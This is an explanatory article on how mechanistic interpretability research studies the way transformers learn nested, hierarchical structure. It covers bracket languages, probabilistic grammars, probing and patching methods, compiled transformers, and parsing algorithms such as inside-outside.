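# How mechanistic interpretability explains the learning of hierarchical structure in language models

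## What does it mean to explain how a language model learns hierarchy?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Developers train it on large amounts of text with no grammatical structure marked, yet current models rarely make grammatical mistakes. This needs explaining because language is *hierarchical*, meaning that words combine into phrases, phrases into larger phrases, and these into sentences. The network receives only a flat sequence. *Mechanistic interpretability* studies the internal computations of trained networks. Some researchers in this field train small models on artificial languages whose rules they wrote, then examine how those models handle phrases nested inside phrases.

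### Nesting in sentences and in brackets

In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table," the verb is plural because its subject, *keys*, is plural. The noun just before the verb, *cabinet*, is singular, but it belongs to the phrase *to the cabinet*, which is part of the larger phrase *the keys to the cabinet*. The correct rule for agreement depends on how the words group into phrases. A rule of agreeing with the most recent noun would produce *is*, and looking back a fixed number of words also fails, because any number of words can separate a subject from its verb. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tests the effect of *agreement attractors*, nouns like *cabinet* that come between the subject and the verb and differ from the subject in number.

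Strings of brackets show the same property in isolation. In the string ([{}]), each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The *depth* at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets.

| Token | ( | [ | { | } | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth after it | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Still open | ( | ( [ | ( [ { | ( [ | ( | none |

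A conventional program checks such a string with a *stack*, a list that grows and shrinks only at its end. It adds each opening bracket to the stack. At each closing bracket, it removes the last entry and checks that the two brackets are the same type. The depth is the number of brackets on the stack.

The set of all correctly nested bracket strings is a *Dyck language*. Dyck-(k, m) has k types of bracket and a depth of at most m, so the string above belongs to Dyck-(3, 3). English sentences can nest in a similar way. In "The keys that the man holds are rusty", each subject opens a dependency that its verb closes, and the inner pair (*man*, *holds*) closes before the outer pair (*keys*, *are*). Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) draw this parallel in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*. They support it with Chomsky and Schützenberger's theorem that any context-free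 language (defined below) can be obtained from a Dyck language by keeping only the strings that fit a simple pattern and then relabelling the symbols. They consider the depth-limited version a more realistic model of human language, because sentences rarely embed clauses in the middle of other clauses more than three deep.

### Grammars and parse trees

A *context-free grammar* is a set of rules, each of which replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols, regardless of the surrounding symbols. A *context-free language* is the set of strings that such a grammar can produce. *Nonterminals* are the hidden symbols that the rules expand, such as "noun phrase" in a grammar of English, and *terminals* are the symbols that appear in the finished text. To generate a string, we start with a root symbol and apply rules until only terminals remain. A *probabilistic* context-free grammar also gives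 each rule a probability, which determines how likely each string is. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) notes that such grammars can produce dependencies over unbounded distances, which simpler models of sequences cannot.

The following grammar is small enough to work through by hand. S is the root, A and B are the other nonterminals, and the terminals are the letters *a* and *b*.

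| Symbol | Becomes (probability) |
|---|---|
| S | A B (0.5), B A (0.5) |
| A | a b (0.5), b a (0.5) |
| B | a a (0.6), b b (0.3), a b (0.1) |

Suppose S becomes A B, then A becomes *a b* and B becomes *a a*. The result is the string *a b a a*. Its *parse tree* records these steps, with S at the top, A and B beneath it, and the four letters at the bottom, but a model trained on this language receives only the letters.

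The pair *a b* can come from either A or B. In *a b a a*, the second pair can only be a B, so the first must be an A. In *a b b a*, the second pair can only be an A, so the first must be a B. This is *local ambiguity*, where a short stretch of text fits several rules and only wider context settles which one applied. A model that works from left to right has to assign probabilities to the third letter before that context is available.

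Bracket strings do not have this difficulty, since a reader can tell at once which two brackets belong together. They can also nest without limit, whereas the small grammar stops after two levels. For one type of bracket, the rules are "X becomes ( X ) X" and "X becomes nothing", so X can reappear each time it is expanded. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) built layered grammars that are locally ambiguous on a much larger scale, with strings of up to 729 symbols. They estimate that a person who had the rules might still need scratch paper and half an hour to decide whether one string was grammatical.

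### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer divides text into *tokens* (words, pieces of words or, in an artificial language, single symbols) and holds a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from it and adds a result to it, so it is always the sum of the original token vector and the results of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

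*Attention heads* move information between positions. Each head computes an *attention pattern*, a set of weights Aᵢⱼ that determine how much position i reads from each earlier position j (and from itself). The head adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ to the residual stream at position i, where xⱼ is the vector that the head reads at position j and W is a learned matrix. The weights determine which positions the information comes from, and W determines what information is moved. *Feed-forward layers* transform the vector at each position separately.

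During training, the model predicts the next token, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error between the prediction and the token that follows. Nobody builds a tree or a stack into the design. In the sentence about the keys, the model predicts the verb from the vector at *cabinet*. Only attention can bring the information that *keys* is plural to that position.

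### Tools for looking inside

Elhage and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide it into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. By their definition, people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal such as controlling it more precisely. That standard is demanding, and the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). Even the first step is hard, because dividing a network into neurons and attention heads does not necessarily give parts that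 each do one job. A single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things.

A *linear probe* tests whether a model's vectors contain a piece of information. The researcher runs the model on many strings, records the vector at each position, and labels it with the value of a variable, such as the bracket depth or the nonterminal above the token. A linear classifier then learns to predict the label from the vector. If the classifier also succeeds on new strings, the variable is *decodable*.

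In *ablation*, researchers remove a component, a direction in the vectors or an attention link to see what the model can no longer do. They overwrite the chosen values with zeros or with their average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the result can be hard to interpret because the vectors carry many facts at once. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its vectors encode that the text is in English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation may spoil the answer by destroying any of these facts.

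*Activation patching* changes one fact about the input, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, and holds the others fixed. To study agreement, we could run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and save its vectors, then run it on "The keys to the cabinet" but overwrite the vector at one layer and position with the saved one. If the model now prefers *is* to *are*, that vector carried the number of the subject. Repeating the test at every layer and position maps where the patch takes effect. In the first layers it should take effect at *keys*, but just before the output it can take effect only at *cabinet*, because attention has moved the information somewhere in between.

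Copying vectors from a run with the wrong answer into a run with the right one tests whether a component is necessary, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can do a job alone, breaking one changes nothing, so the test of necessity misses both. The test of sufficiency misses heads that only work together, because restoring one of them changes nothing. The results also apply only to the kinds of prompt in the experiment.

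### Four claims and the evidence for each

"The model has learned the hierarchy" can mean that the model's behavior is consistent with the hierarchy, that its vectors encode the hierarchy, that it uses this encoding in a specific algorithm, or that training produces that algorithm for a specific reason. Discussions of language models often fail to distinguish these claims, although evidence for one can be weak evidence for another.

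Behaviour is the easiest thing to test, but it is also easy to misread. Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time, to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong in 0.83% of cases. But networks that received only the nouns before the verb, in order, were wrong in less than 5%, so around 95% of cases in ordinary English can be solved without knowledge of phrase structure. The gap was much larger in sentences with four attractors, which are nouns between the subject and verb that differ from the subject in number. There, the full network's error rate was 17.6%, while the noun-only networks' error rate reached 84%. Showing from behaviour that a model has learned a grammatical rule therefore requires test sentences on which the rule and the likely shortcuts give different answers.

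Recent models do well on broad tests of agreement, but high scores don't show how the models arrive at their answers. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) contains more than 128,000 sentence pairs in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in whether the verb agrees with its subject, and a model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. *BLiMPPI* (2026) reports scores between 95.7% and 100% for Google's Gemma 27B in Icelandic, Armenian, Greek, Slovak, Urdu, Dutch and Danish, but only 77.2% in Slovak for OLMo 32B, another open model.

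For a claim about encoding, the usual evidence is a probe. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole parse trees in the vectors of two models trained on ordinary text, BERT (a transformer) and ELMo (a recurrent network). Their trees link words directly to each other, so that *keys* and *are* are one step apart although three words stand between them. The probe is a matrix B, fitted so that for every pair of words

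‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of steps between words i and j in the tree,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the model's vectors for the two words. If the distances come out right, joining the closest words rebuilds the tree. The survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020) gives the results: the best layer of the larger BERT model yielded 82.5% of the correct links, and ELMo 77.0%. Baseline vectors did not yield the trees, which suggests that the structure came from the trained models and that the probe did not invent it.

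Hewitt explains in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that a probe can show that a model encodes syntax in a form the probe can extract. This is only a proxy for whether the model has learned syntax. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes two ways a high score can mislead. First, the probe trains on labelled examples, so it may learn the pattern from surface cues by itself. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on random labels and comparing the scores. Second, the model may encode the information without using it, which no probe can rule out.

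To claim that a network uses a particular algorithm, researchers have to specify the algorithm's intermediate steps. In an early example, *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained small recurrent networks to solve bracketed sums and wrote down two procedures that a network might follow. One solves each bracket separately and stores unfinished results on a stack. The other keeps a single running total and tracks whether to add or subtract. Just after the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the first procedure holds −1 and the second holds 6, so linear probes could distinguish them. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the decoded values correlated at 0.95 with the running total and 0.52 with the separate results. The match was poor for some expression structures, which the running-total procedure did not predict, and Hupkes and colleagues concluded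 that the network only roughly approximated that procedure.

Even a perfect match would have shown only that the running total could be decoded. To show that a variable is *causally used*, researchers have to change it inside the model and get the change in output that the algorithm predicts. For example, a model trained on brackets should follow `([{}` with the closing bracket `]` and `({{}` with `}`. Suppose a certain part of the vector at the last position holds the type of the innermost open bracket. Copying that part from the second run into the first should then make the model prefer `}`. If the model still prefers `]`, it gets the type from somewhere else. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls such swaps interchange interventions and argues that many existing interpretability methods rest on them. Showing that a model implements a full algorithm requires successful swaps for every variable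 in the algorithm, over many inputs. Finding out which components matter is a more modest result. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), for instance, reports overlap between the units used for different types of agreement in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. This narrows down where the computation happens but does not identify its steps.

Far less work exists on why training produces one algorithm and not another. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* says that mechanistic interpretability has generally prioritized describing mechanisms over explaining how and why they form. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) attempts such an explanation, and the small grammar above can illustrate the general idea. When a string begins with *a a* or *b b*, the first pair must be a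 B, and the same continuations follow either pair with the same probabilities. A network that treats the two pairs alike can learn about both from examples of either. That could explain why something like the symbol B would form inside the network, even though the symbol never appears in its training data.

To support such a claim, researchers need to save copies of the model during training and check that the mechanism appears at the predicted point. A better test is to change the supposed cause. For example, if they alter the grammar so that *a a* and *b b* have different continuations, the model's shared treatment of the two should weaken or fail to appear.

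### Origins

Research on how networks represent nested structure is older than the transformer. Millière traces it to Jeffrey Elman's 1991 work, which showed that simple recurrent networks trained on sentences with several embedded clauses could encode information about their nesting. The arithmetic study by Hupkes and colleagues added the comparison of explicit algorithms. Hewitt and Manning then applied syntax probes to BERT, and *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020) trained attention-based networks on bracket strings and found that they attended to the correct earlier bracket. Separately, researchers studying vision models had traced small groups of connected neurons, or *circuits*. Elhage and colleagues extended that approach to transformers in 2021, starting with models that had at most two layers and no feed-forward layers. Allen-Zhu and Li used both probes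 and attention patterns to study transformers trained on difficult grammars they had designed. They argued that researchers can match a network's internals to an algorithm only if the task has a well-defined algorithm, which textbooks provide for context-free grammars.

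## Why train models on invented grammars?

Nobody knows the true probability of the next word in an English text. As Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) explain in *Transparency at the Source*, this means researchers can compare the errors of two models trained on such text, but cannot tell how far either is from the lowest possible error. If a probe finds no trace of a grammatical rule, the model may not have learned the rule, the probe may have missed it, or fluent English may not depend on it.

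Researchers who write the grammar know the exact probabilities, the parse tree of every string and everything the model saw in training. They can also make the language harder or easier by changing the rules. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that one of their grammars can produce more than 10⁸⁰ strings, so a new test string almost certainly did not appear in training, and a model that handles it correctly is not repeating a memorized string.

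### The procedure

A full study has seven steps:

1. Write a grammar.
2. Sample strings from it and keep the parse tree of each.
3. Train a transformer to predict the next symbol, giving it only the strings.
4. Compare its predictions with the exact probabilities.
5. Write down an algorithm that could produce those predictions, including its intermediate variables.
6. Probe the model's vectors for these variables.
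7. Change the variables inside the model and check whether its output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 86 million parameters on 4.9 billion symbols, sampling new strings throughout. If a model failed to learn a grammar, they could rule out a shortage of examples as the cause.

Step 4 relies on a simple ratio:

P(next symbol | text so far) = P(text so far, then next symbol) / P(text so far),

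where each probability on the right covers all strings that begin that way. In the small grammar from the previous section, a string can begin with *a b* in two ways. Either S becomes A B and A becomes *a b*, with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or S becomes B A and B becomes *a b*, with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The total is 0.30. In the first case the third letter comes from B and is *a* with probability 0.7. In the second it comes from A and is *a* with probability 0.5. Strings that begin with *a b a* therefore have probability 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the correct prediction for *a* after *a b* is 0.20 / 0.30, or two thirds.

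A model that always treated *a b* as an A would predict 0.7 instead. This mistake would add only about 0.004 bits to its average error at that position, which is easy to overlook in a total score but shows up when the prediction is compared with the exact probability. Allen-Zhu and Li average this extra error, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, over every position in 20,000 strings.

The exact probabilities also give the lowest error that any model could reach. For the small grammar, it is about 3.25 bits per string. Jumelet and Zuidema calculated this minimum for a grammar with 2.5 million rules, which they had extracted from English sentences. They express error as *perplexity*, the number of equally likely words that would produce the same uncertainty. The minimum was 183.1, and a small model built like OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 192.8. Without the minimum, it would be hard to judge from the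 model's perplexity how well it had learned its language. Because the calculation was slow, they had to base the minimum on a sample of 1,100 words.

*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the last two steps. One of its languages consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator written first. To finish an expression correctly, a model has to track how many more parts it needs. The count starts at one, each digit lowers it by one, and an operator that takes three inputs raises it by two. Menon and colleagues searched the model's vectors with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few *features*. One feature was active exactly when the count was one. If the model used this feature, forcing it to its highest value should have made the model finish after one more part.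 They tried this on an expression that needed four more parts, and the model still produced four. Setting the feature to zero or to its lowest value also made no difference. More than 99% of the strings this model generated were valid, so it must have tracked the count in some other way.

### A task with a known algorithm

Allen-Zhu and Li argue that step 5 requires a known algorithm for the task, and that nobody has one for most of the impressive things language models do. Earlier work had explained how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", but a very simple rule gives the same answer. Allen-Zhu and Li wanted a hard task with a textbook solution.

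For context-free grammars, that solution is *dynamic programming*. The algorithm fills in a table showing which nonterminals could have produced each stretch of the string. It starts with short stretches and combines them into longer ones, so it never solves the same part twice.

A program can fill in the algorithm's table in an enormous number of different orders, and Allen-Zhu and Li consider it nearly impossible to identify the one a transformer follows. They instead look for what every version must do, which is store the table entries on the correct parse tree and read earlier entries to compute later ones.

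Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a grammar of English taken from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with parse trees. A model with only 135,000 parameters learned it well enough that about 95% of the strings it generated were grammatical, and one with 1.3 million parameters reached 99%. By contrast, models much smaller than 86 million parameters could not learn the hardest of the invented grammars. Allen-Zhu and Li judged the English grammar too easy for studying how models handle difficult parsing. Its strings are short, averaging 28 symbols, and neighbouring symbols often reveal which phrase they belong to. For instance, an adverb followed by an adjective can only be part of an adjective phrase.

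This does not show that English is easy. The Treebank grammar had only 156 rules, because Allen-Zhu and Li left out any rule that occurred fewer than 50 times, and its terminals were parts of speech, not words. Jumelet and Zuidema's grammar kept the words, and a model with 12.7 million parameters did not quite reach the minimum perplexity. Even that grammar loses much of what makes English predictable, as the same kind of model reached a lower perplexity, 115.0, when trained on the original sentences. A basic grammar can record that *dog* is a noun and *bark* is a verb, but not that dogs are more likely to bark than cats are. Jumelet and Zuidema's more specialised nonterminals recovered only some of these associations.

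### What each kind of grammar can test

*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) recommends probabilistic context-free grammars because their workings are fully visible, yet they can still have ambiguity and *recursion*, where a phrase contains another phrase of the same kind. The grammars researchers most often use for this work lack ambiguity, recursion, or both.

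| Design | What it isolates | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck languages | Memory for open brackets over long distances | Ambiguity |
| Layered "cfg3" grammars | Parsing with heavy local ambiguity | Recursion, rare rules |
| Random hierarchy model, fixed tree | How much data a network needs to discover hidden symbols | Any need to find where phrases begin and end |
| Random hierarchy model, varying tree | How ambiguity affects learning to parse | Recursion, training on text alone |
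| Tree model with tunable correlation range | Which levels of the tree a network has learned | Ambiguous rules, varying tree shapes, left-to-right prediction |

In a Dyck language, every string is a sequence of correctly nested brackets. The text so far determines the depth and the innermost open bracket at every position, so researchers can check probes and interventions against exact values. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses Dyck languages for this reason. Its basic language, Dyck-(20, 10), has 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10, which allows about 11 trillion different stacks of open brackets. The training set has 10,000 strings, so a model cannot simply memorise what may follow each stack.

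Limiting the depth of nesting does not limit the distance between matching brackets. In ([][][]), the depth never exceeds two, but adding more square brackets can move the outer pair any distance apart. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) argues that human language also combines long distances with shallow nesting. But brackets are never ambiguous, so researchers cannot use these languages to study how a model chooses between possible parse trees.

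Allen-Zhu and Li's cfg3 grammars have seven levels, with the root at the top and the terminals at the bottom. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down. In one of the grammars, symbol 8 can become *1 2* and symbol 9 can become *1 2 1*. A model that has read *1 2* may have reached the end of an 8 or the middle of a 9. The model faces the same uncertainty at higher levels, where it has to infer the symbols as well as the boundaries.

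These languages are harder when they have fewer symbols, because the same short sequences then appear under more parents. The difficult cfg3 grammars have only three symbols at each level below the root, while two easier grammars have up to 27 or 81. Levels don't share symbols, so a phrase can never contain another phrase of its own type, and the nesting always stops at the same depth.

Allen-Zhu and Li say they chose layered grammars partly to obtain "the cleanest interpretability result". In a layered grammar, each terminal has one ancestor at every level, which gives a probe a clear label to predict. Allen-Zhu and Li also gave every rule for a symbol the same probability, because rare rules make a grammar harder to learn and the model harder to analyse.

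Allen-Zhu and Li tested three more families of grammars, in which some rules replace one symbol with a single other symbol, so that branches differ in length. In two of these families, many strings have more than one valid parse tree, just as *a b a b* in the small grammar can be either A B or B A. The hidden symbols in such strings have no unique labels, and Allen-Zhu and Li did not probe the models trained on these two families. For the third family, they generated grammars at random and kept only those whose strings mostly had a single tree. Probing also worked on the models trained on these grammars. The probe results therefore cover a wider range of tree shapes than cfg3 alone, but not languages in which whole strings are often ambiguous.

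Researchers use the random hierarchy model mainly to study why networks learn hierarchy and how many examples they need. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) traces the model's background to De Giuli's random grammars of 2019 and to earlier mathematical work on what deep networks can learn. In the original version, every rule produces the same number of symbols, so all strings have the same length and all trees have the same shape. If each symbol becomes a pair and there are three levels of rules, positions 1 and 2 always share a parent, and positions 1 to 4 always share a grandparent. The network only has to discover which hidden symbol is above each group.

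Pairs from the same parent, like *a a* and *b b* in the small grammar, correlate in the same way with the rest of the string, so a network can group them. Because the rules are random, researchers can calculate how strong these correlations are, and so how many strings a network needs before it can detect them. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* points out that choosing rules that remove the correlations that matter for the task makes learning virtually impossible. The calculations therefore apply to typical grammars of this kind, not to the worst cases.

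That paper also introduces the version with varying trees. Each symbol has some rules that produce pairs and some that produce triples, so with L levels of rules a string can have anywhere from 2ᴸ to 3ᴸ symbols. The grammar allows a fraction f of all possible pairs and triples. When f is low, few wrong groupings are possible, and usually only the correct one remains by the top of the tree. As f rises, the first two symbols of a triple are more likely to also form a valid pair, and eventually whole strings fit several different roots. With varying trees, the network has to find the boundaries between phrases, which are always in the same places in a fixed tree.

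However, the networks in these experiments learn to name the root symbol from labelled examples, and a language model never receives such labels. According to the paper, the task still tests parsing, because a network would need an impractical number of examples to learn the task without reconstructing the hidden tree.

Invented grammars let researchers control how far correlations extend across a string. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) use a fixed tree in which every symbol has two children. Their main experiments have four levels of branching, which produce strings of 16 symbols. They use a parameter k to weaken the upper part of the tree. The generator chooses the symbols k levels below the root separately, each depending only on the root, and then expands them as usual. With k = 0, the full hierarchy remains. With k = 2, a string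 consists of four blocks of four symbols. Symbols within a block correlate closely, but different blocks are related only through the root.

An exact algorithm gives the correct probabilities for each value of k, so Garnier-Brun and colleagues can train a network on the full tree and compare its predictions at each stage of training with those of algorithms that account for only part of the tree. If the network's predictions match those of the algorithm for k = 2, it has learned the correlations within blocks of four but not yet the longer ones. But unlike the random hierarchy model, their grammar does not give the rules equal probabilities, and they do not derive a formula for the number of examples required. Their transformers also read the whole string at once and predict either the root or a missing symbol, rather than the next symbol.

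### Compiling a known program into a transformer

Even when researchers know the grammar, they don't know what algorithm the trained model has learned, so they cannot be sure that a tool for finding mechanisms gives the right answer. They can test the tool on a transformer built to run a program they have already written.

In 2021, Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. Some operations transform the value at each position separately, as feed-forward layers do. Others select positions and average their values, as attention heads do. For example, a program can compute what fraction of the symbols so far are *x* by marking each position with 1 if it holds an *x* and 0 otherwise, then averaging the marks up to the current position. On *x a c x*, the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

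*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Its examples include a program that checks nested brackets. The compiler gives each variable in the program its own part of the residual stream. Because researchers know which program the model runs, they can tell that an interpretability tool is wrong if it reports a different computation.

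Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that their attention is all-or-nothing and that they contain only the components the program needs. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models "a minimum bar" for an interpretability tool. They tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, but the compressed models no longer followed the programs exactly. A compressed sorting model still sorted almost perfectly, but it seemed to store each target position as a single number, while the original used a separate dimension for each position.

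Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) address this in *InterpBench* by training transformers to follow the programs. During training, they swap intermediate values between inputs in both the program and the transformer, and penalise any difference in the outputs. They also swap values in components that the program does not use, and penalise any effect, because those components could otherwise affect the output unnoticed. This produced 86 models with known mechanisms and fairly natural weights. They used 16 of these models to compare tools that search for the components behind a behaviour. ACDC, which removes connections and checks the effect, clearly outperformed a version of subnetwork probing that selects whole components. An earlier comparison, on models whose mechanisms were not known, had been much less clear.

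Researchers can also derive a program from a trained model without first proposing an algorithm. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a small transformer as a very long program in a variant of RASP. They then delete and simplify lines as long as the program matches the model's answers on at least 90% of inputs. For a model that finds the most frequent letter in a string, this reduced 16,201,616 lines to 3. For brackets of one type, nested up to four deep, they obtained a four-line program that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets.

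The method worked mainly on models that could handle strings longer than those in their training data. It succeeded for 9 of the 14 formal languages on which a model could do this, and for none of the 3 on which no model could. It failed, for example, on the language of brackets nested up to three deep. The translation depends on replacing layer normalisation with a simpler, linear step, and the model for this language did not work properly after the change.

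## Which algorithms could a transformer use to process nested structure?

Researchers have to choose a candidate algorithm before they probe a model, because the algorithm determines which variables to look for. Computer scientists developed several algorithms for nested structure long before transformers existed. A stack is enough to match brackets, but an ambiguous grammar requires a program that tracks several possible phrases at once and weighs them against each other.

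### Stacks and bracket strings

A program with a stack reads a bracket string once, from left to right, and remembers only the list of open brackets. With k bracket types and a maximum depth of m, the list takes up to about m log₂ k bits, which is 43 bits for Dyck-(20, 10). A recurrent network has to carry this list from each symbol to the next because it cannot go back to earlier symbols.

A transformer can read earlier positions again, so at each position it needs only the top of the stack. The innermost open bracket is always the most recent opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth. In `([]{}`, the depths after each symbol are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1. The most recent opening bracket with depth 1 is the round one, so the next closing bracket must be `)`. Another opening bracket can follow if the depth is below the maximum, m, and the string can end if the depth is zero. A model that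 computes the depth and finds the innermost open bracket can therefore make the same predictions as a program with a stack, without storing the whole stack.

### Dynamic programming over spans

In an ambiguous grammar, a program that committed to one reading of each phrase would often have to go back and start again. Dynamic programming avoids this with its table of the symbols that could have produced each *span*, or stretch of the string from a position i to a position j. To fill in the table, it needs only one rule:

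X covers i to j if the grammar has a rule X → Y Z and, for some position k, Y covers i to k and Z covers k + 1 to j.

Each letter covers its own position. For the string *a b a a* in the small grammar, the program finds the following phrases:

| Span | Letters | Symbols that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | a b | A, B |
| 2 to 3 | b a | A |
| 3 to 4 | a a | B |
| 1 to 4 | a b a a | S, from A B |

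The letters at positions 2 to 3 fit a rule for A, but that A can't be part of any larger phrase. The first two letters fit both A and B, and only the last row shows which is correct.

A string of n symbols has n(n + 1)/2 spans, and each has at most n − 1 places to split, so the number of steps needed to check every split of every span grows roughly with the cube of n. The number of possible trees can grow exponentially, but many of them share the same phrases.

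### The inside-outside algorithm

The table shows which phrases are possible, but a language model has to predict how likely each next symbol is. The inside-outside algorithm fills in the same table with probabilities. The *inside probability* α(X, i, j) is the probability that X expands into exactly the symbols from i to j:

α(X, i, j) = Σ P(X → Y Z) α(Y, i, k) α(Z, k + 1, j),

where the sum runs over all rules for X and all split points k. This number takes no account of the rest of the string. In the small grammar, *a b* has an inside probability of 0.5 as an A and 0.1 as a B wherever it occurs.

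The *outside weight* β(X, i, j) supplies the context. It is the probability of producing everything before i and after j, with an X filling the gap. It is 1 for the root symbol over the whole string, and the program works down from there:

β(X, i, j) = Σ P(W → Y X) α(Y, k, i − 1) β(W, k, j) + Σ P(W → X Y) α(Y, j + 1, k) β(W, i, k).

The first sum covers cases where X is the right-hand part of a larger phrase W, and the second covers cases where X is the left-hand part. Multiplying α by β and dividing by the probability of the whole string gives the probability that the span is an X.

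Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, proved that no method can predict a hidden word in text from a probabilistic context-free grammar with lower average error than this algorithm. The last letter of a string is a simple case. Suppose a model has read *a b a* and must predict the fourth letter. The first phrase could be an A or a B, which gives the second phrase these outside weights:

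β(B, 3, 4) = P(S → A B) × α(A, 1, 2) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

β(A, 3, 4) = P(S → B A) × α(B, 1, 2) = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

Applying the formula again gives the weights of the two possible letters:

weight of *a* = 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.15

weight of *b* = 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05

The probability of *a* is therefore 0.15 / 0.20, or 0.75. A program that used only the fact that the second phrase began with *a* would have to treat A and B as equally likely. Both letters would then have a weight of 0.3, and the program would predict *a* with probability 0.5. A model's output at this position thus shows whether the model uses the first phrase.

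Predictions earlier in the string take more work, because the program also has to sum over all the ways of completing the unfinished phrases.

### Fixed trees and unknown boundaries

In the small grammar, the two phrases always occupy positions 1 to 2 and 3 to 4. When the tree has a fixed shape like this, inside-outside doesn't need to sum over split points and reduces to *belief propagation*, a general method for computing the probabilities of hidden variables connected in a tree. Each variable sends a list of weights, called a *message*, to each of its neighbours. In the example, the message up from the first phrase contains its inside probabilities, 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B. The message down to the second phrase contains that phrase's outside weights, 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B.

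Garnier-Brun and colleagues use belief propagation as the exact algorithm for their fixed trees. Each string of 16 symbols has only 15 hidden nodes above it, including the root. A parser that did not know the boundaries would have to consider all 120 spans of two or more symbols.

If B could also become *a b a*, phrases would vary in length. After reading *a b a*, a model could be at the end of the first phrase or one letter into the second, so the fourth letter could either start a new phrase or finish the current one. The model would have to keep weights for both possibilities until later letters ruled one out, and it could no longer determine the string's length in advance.

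Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, calculates that three levels of rules already allow 1,872 tree shapes in the random hierarchy model with varying trees. The upward pass finds many phrases that fit their own letters but cannot combine with the rest of the sentence. The downward pass removes them because their outside weight is zero. Sometimes even the whole sentence allows more than one tree, as in Parley's example "I saw him with the binoculars". Inside-outside then adds up the probabilities of both trees.

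### What self-attention can do with brackets

A large enough network can memorise any finite language, as Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*. Theorists therefore study how large a transformer must be, and how its size must grow with the length of the strings or the complexity of the grammar. These are questions about *expressivity*, meaning what a network could compute if someone chose its weights freely.

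Many proofs replace the *soft* attention of real models, which gives every position some weight, with *hard* attention, which gives all the weight to the position with the highest score. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a hard-attention transformer of fixed size cannot recognise correctly nested strings of every length, even with one type of bracket. The proof fixes a small fraction of the symbols so that they capture the attention of every head. The output then depends on only a fixed number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. Hahn also sets the first fifth of the string to opening brackets and the last fifth to closing brackets. The free symbols in between still determine whether the string is correctly nested, but most of them no longer affect the output.

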